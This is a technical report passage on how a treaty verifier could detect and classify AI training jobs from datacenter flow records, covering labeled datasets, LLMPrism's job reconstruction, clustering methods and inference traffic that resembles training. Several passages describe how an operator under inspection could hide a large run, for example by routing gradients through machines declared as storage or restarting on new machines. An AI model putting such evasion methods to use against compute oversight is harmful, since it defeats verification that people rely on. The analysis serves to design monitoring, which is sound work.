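In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released monitoring logs from an academic cluster with 448 GPUs. The logs include GPU readings every 100 milliseconds, processor readings every 10 seconds, and records from the scheduler and file system. They record activity on each machine, but not the traffic between machines.

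In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added labels for 3,430 jobs that ran common neural networks on the cluster. The networks comprise 26 variants from ten families, such as the image model ResNet and the language model BERT. The task is to identify the variant from one minute of readings of GPU utilization, memory, temperature and power. The best classifier was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of the job, but only 83% with the first minute, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

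Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to over 95% by summarizing each job's readings from start to finish. Heim and colleagues cited this result as distinguishing ten model types, but the task was probably harder, since the labels cover 26 variants. Every labeled job was a training run, so the test could not measure how well the readings separate training from inference or simulation, which is the verifier's task.

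The 95% figure is probably also too high for new jobs. A job that uses several GPUs produces several series of readings, and the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 series. Weiss and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the series to training and 20% to testing, without keeping each job's series together. If one series from a six-GPU job is in the test data, the chance that the other five are too is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the classifier has almost certainly trained on readings from the same job. GPUs that share a training job tend to do nearly identical work.

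### Rules for splitting the data

The classifiers for the Berkeley log rows, the Cambridge flows and the MIT series could all have met the same run in training and in the test. What a good score means depends on what the researcher keeps out of the training data:

| Kept out of training | What a good score then shows |
|---|---|
| Single flows, log rows or sensor series | The classifier recognizes more data from runs it has already seen |
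| Whole runs | It recognizes known programs when they run again |
| Whole programs | It recognizes a type of computation in unfamiliar software |
| Whole clusters | It works on unfamiliar hardware and networks |

A verifier needs at least the test in the third row, because an operator can always write a new program. Even that test may be too lenient if the new program uses a communication library seen in training, since Whalen and colleagues found that programs with a shared library were easy to confuse. Holding all programs that use a given library out of training would be safer. A classifier for frontier runs should also be trained on small jobs and tested on larger ones, because labeled examples will be scarce at the largest scale.

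Researchers also need a separate portion of the data for choosing a classifier's settings. Tang and colleagues ended training of their neural networks when validation accuracy stopped improving, and reported the best validation accuracy as the result. Choosing the best of many attempts tends to inflate the score.

### Public traces of AI jobs

Several groups publish recordings, or traces, of AI jobs, mostly to help engineers design faster systems. Chakra is a standard trace format from MLCommons, an industry group that also runs AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) presents the format as a tool for measuring performance and designing hardware and software together. The paper describes a trace as a graph of the job's operations, including computation, memory use and communication, with their timing and dependencies.

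A Chakra trace records that a collective operation took place, but not how the messages traveled, as *Towards a Standardized Representation for Deep Learning Collective Algorithms* (2024) notes. The same gradient sum could go around a ring or through a tree, and the two would produce different flow matrices. A researcher has to assume one or the other to turn the trace into flows.

Access to traces is also limited. Meta (2023) reported that it collected execution traces from its production servers every day, and that MLCommons was gathering traces from several companies into a shared suite. But MLCommons' *Chakra comes of age* (2026) still describes production workloads as hidden behind proprietary code and models. Slides from MLCommons list support for inference, including the KV cache, as future work.

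*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has better labels. It contains over 100 workloads, each with a card that states the model, whether the job is training or inference, how engineers divided the job, and the hardware and software it ran on. The inference jobs process requests in batches, so the collection does not yet include a live service. The cards are public, but users must contribute a trace of a workload before they can get the raw traces for it.

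The recordings of scientific and AI jobs that Shen and colleagues published come closest to what a verifier needs. They include language models on up to 256 GPUs, as well as ICON and the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS. But the AI jobs ran on a modern GPU supercomputer and the scientific jobs on an older cluster without GPUs, so a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing the cluster rather than the type of job. The training recordings also cover only two steps each, taken after a warm-up, so they would miss less frequent events such as saving checkpoints.

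For inference, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* describes a release of 10,056 sessions in which AI agents called language models 241,674 times.

The 2026 release contains the full text, token counts and timing of each request, but no network traffic. A researcher could generate traffic data for a verifier by sending the same requests to a real serving cluster and recording the flows between the chips.

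Replay tools could produce traffic from the other collections as well. Meta's tool *Mystique* (2023) repeats the operations of a recorded job without the original tensor values, so a company might be able to share a realistic job without sharing its model or data. *Towards Easy and Realistic Network Infrastructure Testing for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Yoo, Lao and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying jobs without GPUs. Ordinary servers would follow a Chakra graph, wait for as long as each calculation would have taken, and send meaningless data of the right size over a real network. That would suit flow records, which don't include content, but the researchers had not yet built the system or checked how closely it imitates GPUs.

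### What a sufficient testbed would contain

A sufficient testbed would run large training jobs, model serving, scientific simulations and small permitted jobs on the same machines, so that no one could infer the type of job from the equipment. It would record each job from start to finish, including the loading phase that made the MIT jobs hard to tell apart. Flow records would be enough for most of this and would avoid the storage problem Popeanga faced. The number of test runs needed would depend on the false-alarm rate the treaty allows.

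Scale is the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers can label traffic reliably on a university rack or a four-GPU cluster, but few organizations other than large operators have enough chips to do so for a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers run or simulate workloads to collect labeled data on every hardware configuration they offer that could train a frontier model, and that providers with similar equipment pool their data. But under an international agreement, the operator supplying the labels might also be the party under inspection, in which case the verifier would have to choose the test jobs and watch them run.

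The testbed would also need to use different hardware and software for the classifier's training data and its test data. Ding and colleagues show that software alone can change the fastest way to split a model across GPUs. They tuned two training programs, TorchTitan and Megatron-LM, for the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 16 GPUs. TorchTitan ran fastest with four copies of the model, each split into four pipeline stages. Megatron-LM ran fastest with one copy, with each layer split four ways and the layers divided into four pipeline stages. With only one copy, there is no exchange of gradients between copies. A classifier that had learned to look for that exchange in TorchTitan traffic could miss the same model training under Megatron-LM.

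Finally, the testbed would have to run several customers' jobs at once. Popeanga ran one service at a time to avoid interference, and the control program had a record of which machines belonged to it. Shen and colleagues can merge recordings of separate jobs onto shared machines in simulation, which is an easy way to start. In a working data center, the verifier would see all the flows together and have to separate them by job before classifying anything.

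## How LLMPrism recovers job boundaries and size from flow records

Companies that rent GPUs to many customers already face the verifier's sorting problem. They can record traffic on their own network but usually cannot inspect customers' code, so they have little information when a training job slows down. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that reconstructs the jobs from flow records and a list of which chip sits in which machine. The system has run since October 2024 on a production platform where many customers train language models. It is the fullest demonstration so far that flow records can reveal which chips work together, how many there are, and how they divide the work.

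### From flows to jobs

Take four machines, A to D, with two chips each, and a customer who trains one model on all eight chips. Machine A holds the first half of the model's layers and B the second half. C and D hold a second copy, divided the same way. Inside each machine, the two chips split every layer between them. The flow records then contain eight pairs of chips:

- A1–B1, A2–B2, C1–D1 and C2–D2, which pass activations along the pipeline;
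- A1–C1, A2–C2, B1–D1 and B2–D2, which combine the gradients of the two copies.

No record connects chip 1 with chip 2, because tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the machine.

LLMPrism first groups chips that exchange data over the network. Suppose a job uses two chips in each of four machines, A, B, C and D. Chips A1, B1, C1 and D1 form one group, and A2, B2, C2 and D2 form another. The two groups exchange no data over the network, so this step alone would identify two jobs of four chips each. LLMPrism then checks which machines each group uses. Because both groups use the same four machines, it merges them into one job of eight chips.

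Real clusters need this extra merge because traffic between servers travels only between GPUs in the same position within each server, as Wang and colleagues calculated. Without it, a conventional job on 128 eight-GPU servers would look like eight jobs of 128 GPUs each. The merge works only if each set of machines hosts a single job, which is often true for training. *MonkeyTree* reports that each training job in a shared GPU cluster occupies one or more whole servers.

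Suppose instead that two customers share the four machines, one training on A and B and the other on C and D. The pipeline flows are the same as before, and the only difference in the records is that the gradient flows between the copies are missing. LLMPrism therefore finds two groups on A and B and two on C and D, and reports two jobs of four chips each.

Flow records identify network cards, so the program also has to match cards to GPUs. This is usually easy. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitoring system in Alibaba's cloud, reports that data centers built for language models typically give each GPU its own card. But *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an option in NVIDIA's communication software that copies data to another GPU in the same server and sends it through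 that GPU's card. The record then identifies the wrong GPU but the right server, so the job boundary usually stays correct.

### From flows to training steps

Training is repetitive, so its flows arrive in bursts. Suppose A1 sends activations to B1 at 0, 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds, and again at 600, 640, 680 and 720. The gaps within each burst last 40 milliseconds, and the gap between the bursts lasts 480. LLMPrism treats the long gap as the boundary between two training steps, so a step takes 600 milliseconds.

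It then counts how many different flow sizes each pair of chips uses within a step:

| Pair | Transfers in each direction per step | Distinct sizes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 4 of 10 MB | 1 | Pipeline parallelism |
| A1–C1 | 6 of 50 MB and 2 of 30 MB | 2 | Data parallelism |

Pipeline transfers are all the same size because the software splits each batch into equal portions, whose activations take up equal space. Gradient transfers vary in size because the software bundles gradients from layers of different sizes, and the last bundle holds whatever remains.

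The rule can fail if some records are missing or all the bundles are the same size, but a program can correct some of the resulting errors by checking that the labels are consistent. If chips X and Y hold copies of the same part of the model, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z must hold copies too, so a "pipeline" label between X and Z is wrong.

The gradient exchange comes at the end of a step, so once LLMPrism has identified which flows carry gradients, it can mark where each step ends and draw a timeline for every chip. The platform's engineers use these timelines to find slow steps and slow machines.

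This part of the method needs much finer records than finding job boundaries. A record that adds up all bytes between two cards over a minute still shows that they belong to the same job, but it doesn't show the size of each transfer or the gaps between transfers. Steps also vary in length, so a program that assumed a fixed length would misplace some step boundaries. Yao, Hu and colleagues, in *Holmes*, measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice the usual time.

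### Results on the production platform

LLMPrism found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, so the average job had at most about 152 GPUs, which is small compared with a frontier run. Nineteen jobs are also too few to show that the error rate is low, because a method that got 14% of jobs wrong would still have a 6% chance of getting all 19 right.

Jiang and colleagues tested the parallelism labels on five larger jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. With one minute of data, 96.00% of the labels were correct, and correction raised this to 100%. The many pairs of chips in each job all run the same software with the same settings, so the sample is closer to five examples than to thousands. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, which is less than a tenth of a second for a 30-second step.

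The main limit of this evidence is that the platform hosts training jobs. LLMPrism finds and describes jobs on the assumption that they are training. Nobody tested whether it can tell training from other workloads, so its false-alarm rate on model serving and scientific simulation is unknown.

The size rule would probably do badly at telling training from other workloads, because it chooses between two kinds of training traffic. It would classify a simulation that exchanges borders of constant size as pipeline parallelism. It might classify a model-serving pipeline as data parallelism, because requests differ in length and so the pipeline's activations vary in size. In both cases, the boundary around the job could still be right. A verifier could use LLMPrism's merging steps to sort the traffic by job and then give each job to a separate classifier.

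### Alibaba's method with one reading per second

The monitoring system that Liu and colleagues describe infers a job's structure from coarser data. Alibaba's platform has more than 40,000 GPUs and runs about 2,000 training jobs at once. The company cannot see how customers divide their models, but it can read each network card's throughput once per second. A typical training step takes about 30 seconds, so these readings still show the steps repeating. However, in one job's chart, bursts close to the link's full speed appear as only 15 gigabits per second.

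The system converts each card's readings into a frequency profile, which shows how strongly the traffic repeats at different intervals, and groups cards with similar profiles. Cards in the same group probably run the same part of different copies of the model. Three rules narrow the possible groupings: the groups should be nearly equal in size, their average size should evenly divide the job's total number of cards, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.

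In a 512-GPU job, groups of eight would mean eight copies of the model, each on 64 GPUs. Earlier pipeline stages start their bursts earlier, so the timing of the bursts gives the order of the stages. In one 512-GPU example, each GPU could reach 64 destinations through switches serving its own position but used only nine, which fits seven partners in other copies and two neighbors in the pipeline.

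This would be useful to a verifier who could get port counters but not flow records. A large limitation is that Alibaba's system gets the list of machines in a job from the control software that started it, rather than working out the list itself, and an operator under inspection could falsify that list. The published accuracy figures (98.2% precision and 99.3% recall) measure how well the system detected network failures, not how often the inferred groups were right.

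Alibaba observed that customers tend to request standard numbers of GPUs, such as 128, 512 or 1,024, because these divide evenly into copies and stages. This pattern could help check LLMPrism's output. If flow records suggest a job of 1,016 GPUs, the verifier should suspect that the records of one eight-GPU server are missing.

### How much of the traffic stays local

In *UB-Mesh*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed the traffic of an in-house Huawei mixture-of-experts model to decide where a training cluster needs its fastest links. The model also uses sequence parallelism, which splits long texts among chips that then gather each other's partial results.

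| Type of parallelism | Share of training traffic |
|---|---|
| Tensor | 52.9% |
| Sequence | 44.08% |
| Expert | 1.54% |
| Data | 1.34% |
| Pipeline | 0.14% |

Tensor and sequence parallelism make up about 97% of the traffic. Tensor-parallel exchange typically stays within groups of 8 to 64 adjacent chips. If sequence-parallel exchange also stays within these groups, the switches outside them carry only about 3% of the bytes. Wang and colleagues, who did not count sequence parallelism, calculated a lower local share of over 75% for conventional models. Both figures are calculations for particular models, so the split will vary.

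Losing 97% of the bytes does little harm to LLMPrism's method of finding job boundaries. In the four-machine example, the tensor-parallel traffic was never visible, and the program needed only evidence that two chips on different machines had exchanged data. The loss would do more harm to a verifier who tried to estimate a model's size from the total traffic.

If the fast local network is large enough, a whole job could run inside it and bypass the switches above, as with Google's TPU pods. The verifier would then need records from the chips or from the smaller switches within the racks. Huawei's design, for example, connects up to about 8,000 chips in one high-bandwidth group and links neighboring chips directly. Its designers estimate that passive electrical cables about a meter long make up 86.7% of all cables and that the design needs 98% fewer large switches than a conventional network.

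Very large jobs cause the opposite problem. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta spreads training over several data-center buildings because one building often cannot hold so many chips. Delays between buildings are 30 times those within a rack, so data parallelism spans the longest distances. Records from one building would show what looks like a complete job but is a fraction of a larger one. To join the fractions, a verifier needs records of the links between buildings, where heavy, regular traffic would be a strong sign that a job continues in another building.

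### Errors that merge separate jobs

LLMPrism's merging rule treats strong and weak connections alike, so a single shared machine can join unrelated jobs. Suppose one customer trains on machines A and B, another trains on C and D, and all four read training data from the same storage server. If the records include storage traffic, the rule puts them all in one group. If a monitoring program sends test packets between all machines, the rule would put the whole data center in one group.

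If a cluster has a separate storage network, the verifier can leave out that network's records. Otherwise, the verifier needs a list of storage addresses or a rule that ignores machines that communicate with very many others. A minimum byte count would remove test packets, which are tiny, but it would not reliably filter out storage traffic, which is larger.

The operator could also use any exemption to hide a connection. Two halves of a large training run could exchange gradients through a machine the operator has declared as storage, much as some systems openly use parameter servers, which are central machines that collect updates from many workers. The verifier would therefore have to keep watching the exempted machines for large transfers that recur at every training step.

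Jobs can also share servers. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) reports an experiment in which an inference service, a data-processing job and a training job all ran on the same two eight-GPU servers. Suppose one job uses GPUs 1 to 4 on both servers and another uses GPUs 5 to 8. Grouping GPUs that exchange data would keep the jobs separate, but LLMPrism's next step would combine them because they occupy the same two servers. Their burst patterns might make it possible to separate them again, because unrelated jobs rarely send bursts at the same intervals. That would be difficult if the jobs shared individual GPUs, because each GPU's traffic would mix both patterns.

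A window that covers too much time has a similar effect. When one customer's job ends, another customer gets some of its machines. A day's records would connect the first job to the second through the machines they had in common, then the second to a third, and so on. On Alibaba's platform, over half of the containers (the software packages in which customers' programs run) last less than an hour, so a day's records would merge many jobs there.

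All these errors cause false alarms because they make jobs look larger than they are. The remaining errors make a large job look small, which matters more to a verifier because a violation can then pass as a permitted job.

### Errors that split a job or hide part of it

If the window is too short, it may contain no gradient exchange. The four-machine job would then look like two four-chip jobs run by different customers. If the 512-GPU job with eight copies exchanged gradients every 30 seconds, a 10-second window between exchanges would show eight 64-GPU jobs. One minute was long enough for the five jobs that Jiang and colleagues tested, but it would be too short for low-communication training, in which the groups may work separately for much longer.

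Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its own attempts, makes it harder to choose a window. Some chips generate the attempts while others update the model. *OrchestrRL* (2026) shows the traffic of a job with 40 chips for generation and 32 for training. The training chips exchange data in the usual ways, while the generation chips communicate almost entirely within small groups. Traffic between the two sides is sparse. The training chips send new model weights at the end of a stage, and the generation chips send back their attempts in small messages.

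In a short window, a 72-chip job could look like a 32-chip training job beside several small inference jobs. A longer window that includes a weight update would connect the trainers to the generators and show all 72 chips as one job. Ignoring small flows, which helps against test packets, might remove the samples that the generators send back but should keep the weights. A verifier would probably have to analyze the same records with several window lengths and investigate when the results differ.

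Jobs on one chip or in one server leave no traces at switches, so LLMPrism would miss them. *OmniPilot* (2026) reports that requests for a single H100 made up 43% of demand on a shared cluster, and requests for a single A100 another 38%. Each of these jobs is far too small to be a frontier run. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that large jobs used most of the computing time on a cluster for developing language models, even though small jobs were more numerous. Missing single-chip and single-server jobs would matter more if an operator split one project into many of them.

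The machine-matching rule can also fail when a few records are missing. In the four-machine example, if the records of chip D2's flows are missing, the number 1 chips still occupy A, B, C and D, but the number 2 chips seem to occupy only A, B and C. A program that requires identical sets would report two jobs instead of one. A program that accepts nearly identical sets would avoid this error, but might merge separate jobs that share some machines.

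Finally, the chips taking part in a job change while it runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. Over the 54 days that Meta took to train Llama 3, that would be about 466 failures. The operator may replace a failed machine with a spare from elsewhere in the building. Huawei's design includes a spare chip in each rack of 64, and Meta's communication software can continue training when some of the chips drop out. When a network port fails, the software by Zhang and colleagues switches the traffic to a backup connection, which can change the list of network cards even if the list of machines stays the same.

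Operators also move healthy jobs between machines, and *MonkeyTree* proposes doing this with training jobs to relieve congested links. Liu and colleagues found that large jobs could take up to 10 minutes to start all their containers, so early flow records would understate a job's size.

A verifier can handle most of these changes by comparing each window with the next. If 127 of a job's 128 machines are the same as an hour ago, it is almost certainly the same job. The comparison fails when the operator pauses a run and restarts it on entirely different machines. The run would then appear in the records as one job ending and another beginning, and each might be too short to exceed a limit on total computation. Checkpoint traffic could link the two, because the new machines have to load the model that the old ones saved.

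### General methods for finding groups in a network

Finding job boundaries is a graph clustering problem. In a communication graph, each machine is a point, and a link joins any two machines that exchange data, often weighted by the number of bytes. LLMPrism begins with the simplest method, which puts all connected points in one group. Most general-purpose methods instead look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, so they can tolerate some stray flows between jobs.

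*Using Structural and Semantic Information to Identify Software Components* (2021) describes three common community-detection algorithms. Louvain moves points between groups as long as this improves a score called modularity. Leiden does the same but guarantees that each group is well connected. Infomap uses a random walk along the links and looks for groups in which the walk tends to stay.

Modularity compares the traffic inside each group with the amount one would expect if the same chips chose their partners at random:

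**Q = sum over all groups of [ I/T − (E/2T)² ]**

T is the total weight of all links, I is the weight of the links inside the group, and E is the sum of the link weights of every chip in the group. In the four-machine example, a data-parallel pair exchanges 9 times as many bytes as a pipeline pair, close to the ratio in Huawei's analysis. If each pipeline link has a weight of 1 and each data-parallel link has a weight of 9, T is 40.

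Suppose a program puts all the number 1 chips in one group and all the number 2 chips in another, as LLMPrism does at first. Each group has I = 20 and E = 40, so Q = 2 × (20/40 − (40/80)²) = 0.50. If the program cuts the pipeline links instead, it gets four data-parallel pairs, each with I = 9 and E = 20. This grouping is wrong, but it scores higher, with Q = 4 × (9/40 − (20/80)²) = 0.65. Even after merging groups on the same machines, the program would report two jobs of four chips, one for each half of the model.

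The result also depends on what else is running. If two more identical jobs run elsewhere in the data center, T rises to 120. Keeping the pipelines whole then scores 0.83 and cutting them scores 0.82, so the program would identify all three jobs correctly. A verifier cannot rely on a method whose result for one customer's job changes when unrelated customers start theirs. Infomap could make a similar mistake, because its walker would follow a pipeline link only one time in ten if it chose links in proportion to bytes.

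Measurements on ordinary data centers also favor specialized methods. *NetSlicer* (Schiff, Ziv and colleagues, 2018) tested ways to recover the boundaries of 40, 58 and 85 applications in three production data centers. Modularity clustering performed worst. The paper's own method first groups machines that contact similar partners on similar ports, then merges groups that are strongly connected. It gives little weight to partners that almost everyone contacts, and it prevents highly connected machines from joining many groups. A verifier would need this kind of filter for shared storage. The study used only the packets that open and close ordinary internet connections, without byte counts, so its scores do not carry over to AI clusters.

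*CloudCluster* (Panda, Amjad and colleagues, 2022) used the full matrix of traffic between virtual machines to group them by their function within a cloud service. It scored over 92% on both homogeneity (each group contains machines of one kind) and completeness (machines of one kind end up in the same group). Applied to training, a similar method might group all the chips that hold the first pipeline stage, even if they belong to different customers' jobs. It could still help describe a job once the verifier knows the job's boundary.

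Another method allows groups to overlap, which suits machines that several jobs share. Foerster, Marette and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Communication Clusters in Datacenters*, divided traffic from Facebook's web, database and data-processing clusters into time steps, kept only the busiest pairs in each, and looked for sets of senders and receivers with many links between them. Small groups produced much of the traffic and were fairly stable. They had no list of the true groups, so they measured how well their groups fitted the traffic. Keeping only the busiest pairs would also be risky on an AI cluster. In the four-machine job, the busiest half of the pairs are the four that exchange gradients, and discarding the others would cut the pipeline, as modularity does.

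For AI training, the simple rule of treating each connected group of chips as one job is probably the better starting point, because separate jobs have little need to exchange data over the compute network. The verifier would first exclude storage, monitoring and other shared services, then apply the rule and check the resulting groups against the timing of their traffic bursts.

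## Serving and recommendation systems whose internal traffic resembles training

Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism only on training jobs, so its false-alarm rate on model serving is unknown. If serving moved little data between machines, a verifier could rule it out by volume alone. Si and colleagues, who built Meta's communication software for clusters of over 100,000 GPUs, write that inference needs less network throughput than training, though it tolerates only very short delays. They put one exchange between a model's experts at a few megabytes, and their largest complete inference test used 16 servers. Proposals to cap the traffic between groups of chips also depend on the claim that inference needs less throughput than training.

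The claim holds for a model that fits in one server, because its chips exchange data over links that no switch records. But engineers now often spread one inference service over many servers, and the traffic between those servers can be as heavy as training traffic.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill, which processes the prompt, needs mostly arithmetic, while decode, which generates the answer, spends most of its time reading memory. Many operators therefore give each stage its own machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by engineers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this the standard architecture for large-scale serving. With this split, the prefill machine must send each request's KV cache across the network to a decode machine.

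The cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. Models keep several such pairs side by side, called key-value heads. The size is therefore:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number**

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. If its prefill machines process 10,000 tokens per second, they send about 3.3 gigabytes (26 gigabits) per second. Users send the same tokens as roughly 40 kilobytes of text per second, so an observer who sees only the external traffic can tell almost nothing about the internal traffic it causes.

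The cache is also large compared with the transfers inside a divided model. Xu and colleagues' formula gives about 33 kilobytes per token for a pipeline link in a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, a tenth as much as the cache.

Newer models compress the cache. Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026), in *An Internet for the KV Cache*, report that the cache for 100,000 tokens shrank from 9 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1 gigabyte in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 10,000 tokens per second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 10 kilobytes per token would produce only 0.1 gigabytes of traffic per second, while the uncompressed example produces 33 times as much. A verifier who set a volume limit using one of these models would badly misjudge the other.

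The Moonshot and Tsinghua engineers timed prefill for several models on servers with eight H200 GPUs. They divided the size of each cache by the time the server took to compute it to get the rate at which the server must send data to keep up. Some of the models use full attention in every layer, so each layer processes a token using all earlier ones, and the cache grows with every token. Hybrid models use full attention in only a few layers, and the other layers keep a state of fixed size.

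| Model | Layers with full attention | 1K-token prompts | 32K-token prompts | 128K-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | All | 4.9 Gbps | 59.9 Gbps | 47.8 Gbps |
| Qwen3-235B | All | 4.1 Gbps | 33.4 Gbps | 21.5 Gbps |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 in 4 | 4.1 Gbps | 8.3 Gbps | 7.5 Gbps |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 in 8 | 7.3 Gbps | 2.6 Gbps | 1.5 Gbps |

Prompt length affects traffic as much as the model does. A server running MiniMax-M2.5 has to send twelve times as much data per second with 32K-token prompts as with 1K-token prompts. The engineers calculate that 512 GPUs handling the longer prompts would send a total of 3.8 terabits per second with MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 gigabits per second with Ring-2.5-1T.

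The smaller caches can also be sent outside the data center. In a case study, the same engineers placed 32 GPUs for long prompts in one cluster and 64 GPUs for everything else in another, connected by a link of about 100 gigabits per second. They calculated from measured prefill times that the caches would use about 13 gigabits per second of that link. Ray and colleagues propose storing caches with other cloud providers. Moving a one-gigabyte cache over a 10-gigabit internet link takes 0.8 seconds and costs about 9 cents, while recomputing it on eight B200 GPUs takes about 15 seconds and costs 47 cents.

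If operators adopt such designs, the external traffic from serving will no longer always be tiny. A verifier would also have to interpret heavy traffic between buildings more carefully, because it could mean that one training run spans both buildings or that one building processes prompts for the other.

### Caches in a shared store

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document or a software project's code. A service can keep the cache for that text and load it when the next request needs it. One server soon runs out of room, because the cache for 10 million tokens takes over a terabyte even for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Operators therefore combine spare memory in many servers into one shared pool.

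In *CALVO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with one GPU that fetched caches from a second server's memory over a 400-gigabit link. One of their test sets pairs long documents, averaging 28,100 tokens, with questions averaging 28 tokens. Loading the cache could take 90% or more of the wait for the first token of the answer. One sampled request spent 0.361 seconds loading and 0.019 seconds computing. Even so, loading cut the wait by over 88% compared with processing the whole text again, so operators have a good reason to accept the traffic.

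Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 3.7 gigabytes for the average document. At 1.2 requests per second, one of the loads in the experiment, a single GPU would receive about 35 gigabits per second if every document came from the other server. This is close to a worst case, since the researchers chose long documents and short questions to study heavy loading. They also simulated the requests' arrival times.

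A shared cache pool makes it harder to find job boundaries. The pool may consist of memory in the GPU servers, in which case any server may fetch a cache from any other. A list of storage addresses to ignore would not help then, because it would exclude all traffic to and from the GPUs.

### Experts on separate machines

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few experts, so during decode each expert has too few tokens to keep a chip busy. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that solves this by splitting decode between two kinds of machine. Attention machines hold the KV caches and compute how each token relates to earlier ones. Each expert machine holds one expert and receives tokens from many attention machines.

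The traffic of one layer follows directly. An activation consists of h numbers of b bytes each. The attention machine sends it to K experts and gets K results of the same size back:

**bytes per token per layer = 2 × K × h × b**

Mixtral 8x22B selects 2 of its 8 experts for each token and has 6,144 two-byte numbers per activation. One layer therefore moves 2 × 2 × 6,144 × 2 = 49,152 bytes per token, and all 56 layers move about 2.8 megabytes. At 10,000 generated tokens per second, the total would be about 27.5 gigabytes per second, over eight times the traffic in the uncompressed cache example. The same formula gives higher figures for the other two models that the researchers tested:

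| Model | Experts per token | Layers | Per token and layer | Per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (141 billion parameters) | 2 of 8 | 56 | 49 KB | 2.8 MB |
| DBRX (132 billion) | 4 of 16 | 40 | 98 KB | 3.9 MB |
| Scaled-MoE (317 billion) | 4 of 32 | 48 | 131 KB | 6.3 MB |

Each message is small. With 128 tokens in a batch and each attention machine's work split between two GPUs, every attention GPU sends an average of 196,608 bytes to each expert GPU. For eight experts, that is about 1.6 megabytes per layer, which is consistent with the few megabytes that Si and colleagues report. The total is large because the machines exchange data twice in each of 56 layers for every batch of new tokens, so small messages don't reliably indicate low traffic volume.

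Training the same layer would move twice as many bytes per token, because the backward pass repeats both exchanges. This difference helps a verifier little without knowing how many tokens the chips process per second, because a service that handles twice as many tokens per second would produce the same expert traffic as the training run.

The communication software can also change the traffic volume even when the work stays the same. Inference programs often record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it, which fixes the size of every transfer in advance. Si and colleagues explain that the software must then allow for the case in which all tokens choose the same expert, and fill the unused space with meaningless data. Their replacement sends only the real data, and in one test on 16 servers it cut the time for a decode step from 164 to 27 milliseconds. If a verifier calibrated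 a classifier on the old software, the classifier's volume limits could be wrong after an update.

Some of this traffic never reaches an ordinary switch, because expert machines can sit in one rack-scale system, such as NVIDIA's NVL72, and use its internal links. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the networks of such systems and attributes 32.4% of GLM-5.2's decode time to communication. The data exchange is therefore substantial even where a verifier would not see it.

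### How the volumes compare with training

The 512-GPU training job in the earlier example has eight copies of a model, each divided over 64 GPUs, and a step of 30 seconds. If the model has 70 billion parameters, its gradients take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so each GPU holds about 2.2 gigabytes. By the ring formula, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 2.2, or about 3.8 gigabytes, per step. That averages only about 1 gigabit per second over the step.

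Engineers could instead spread the parameters over all 512 GPUs to save memory. Each eight-GPU server would then send about 413 gigabytes per step, or about 14 gigabits per second for each GPU. A shorter step would raise the rate in proportion.

During decode, a MegaScale-Infer attention machine with two GPUs might work on three batches of 128 tokens in rotation. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues allow at most 150 milliseconds per token. At that limit, the machine would send 384 tokens through 56 layers every 150 milliseconds, or about 14 gigabits per second per GPU, and a faster service would send more.

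| Work | Average traffic per GPU |
|---|---|
| Prefill with Ring-2.5-1T, 32K-token prompts | 0.3 Gbps |
| Training, gradients of eight copies | 1 Gbps |
| Prefill with MiniMax-M2.5, 32K-token prompts | 7.5 Gbps |
| Training, parameters spread over all GPUs | 14 Gbps |
| Decode with separate expert machines, Mixtral 8x22B | 14 Gbps |
| Loading stored documents, Llama-3.1-8B | 35 Gbps |

All six figures are calculated from sizes and times, not measured at a switch. They cover different models and leave out some smaller transfers, so their exact order means little. But they overlap so widely that an average volume cannot separate serving from training unless the verifier also knows the model and how engineers divided it. Si and colleagues may still be right about Meta's own workloads, but their statement is too general to serve as a rule for other operators.

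### ByteDance's parameter servers

Recommendation systems, which choose the videos, articles or advertisements to show each user, are another large use of AI in data centers. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems behind TikTok and the news app Toutiao, both owned by ByteDance. By January 2022, these systems ran on tens of thousands of machines.

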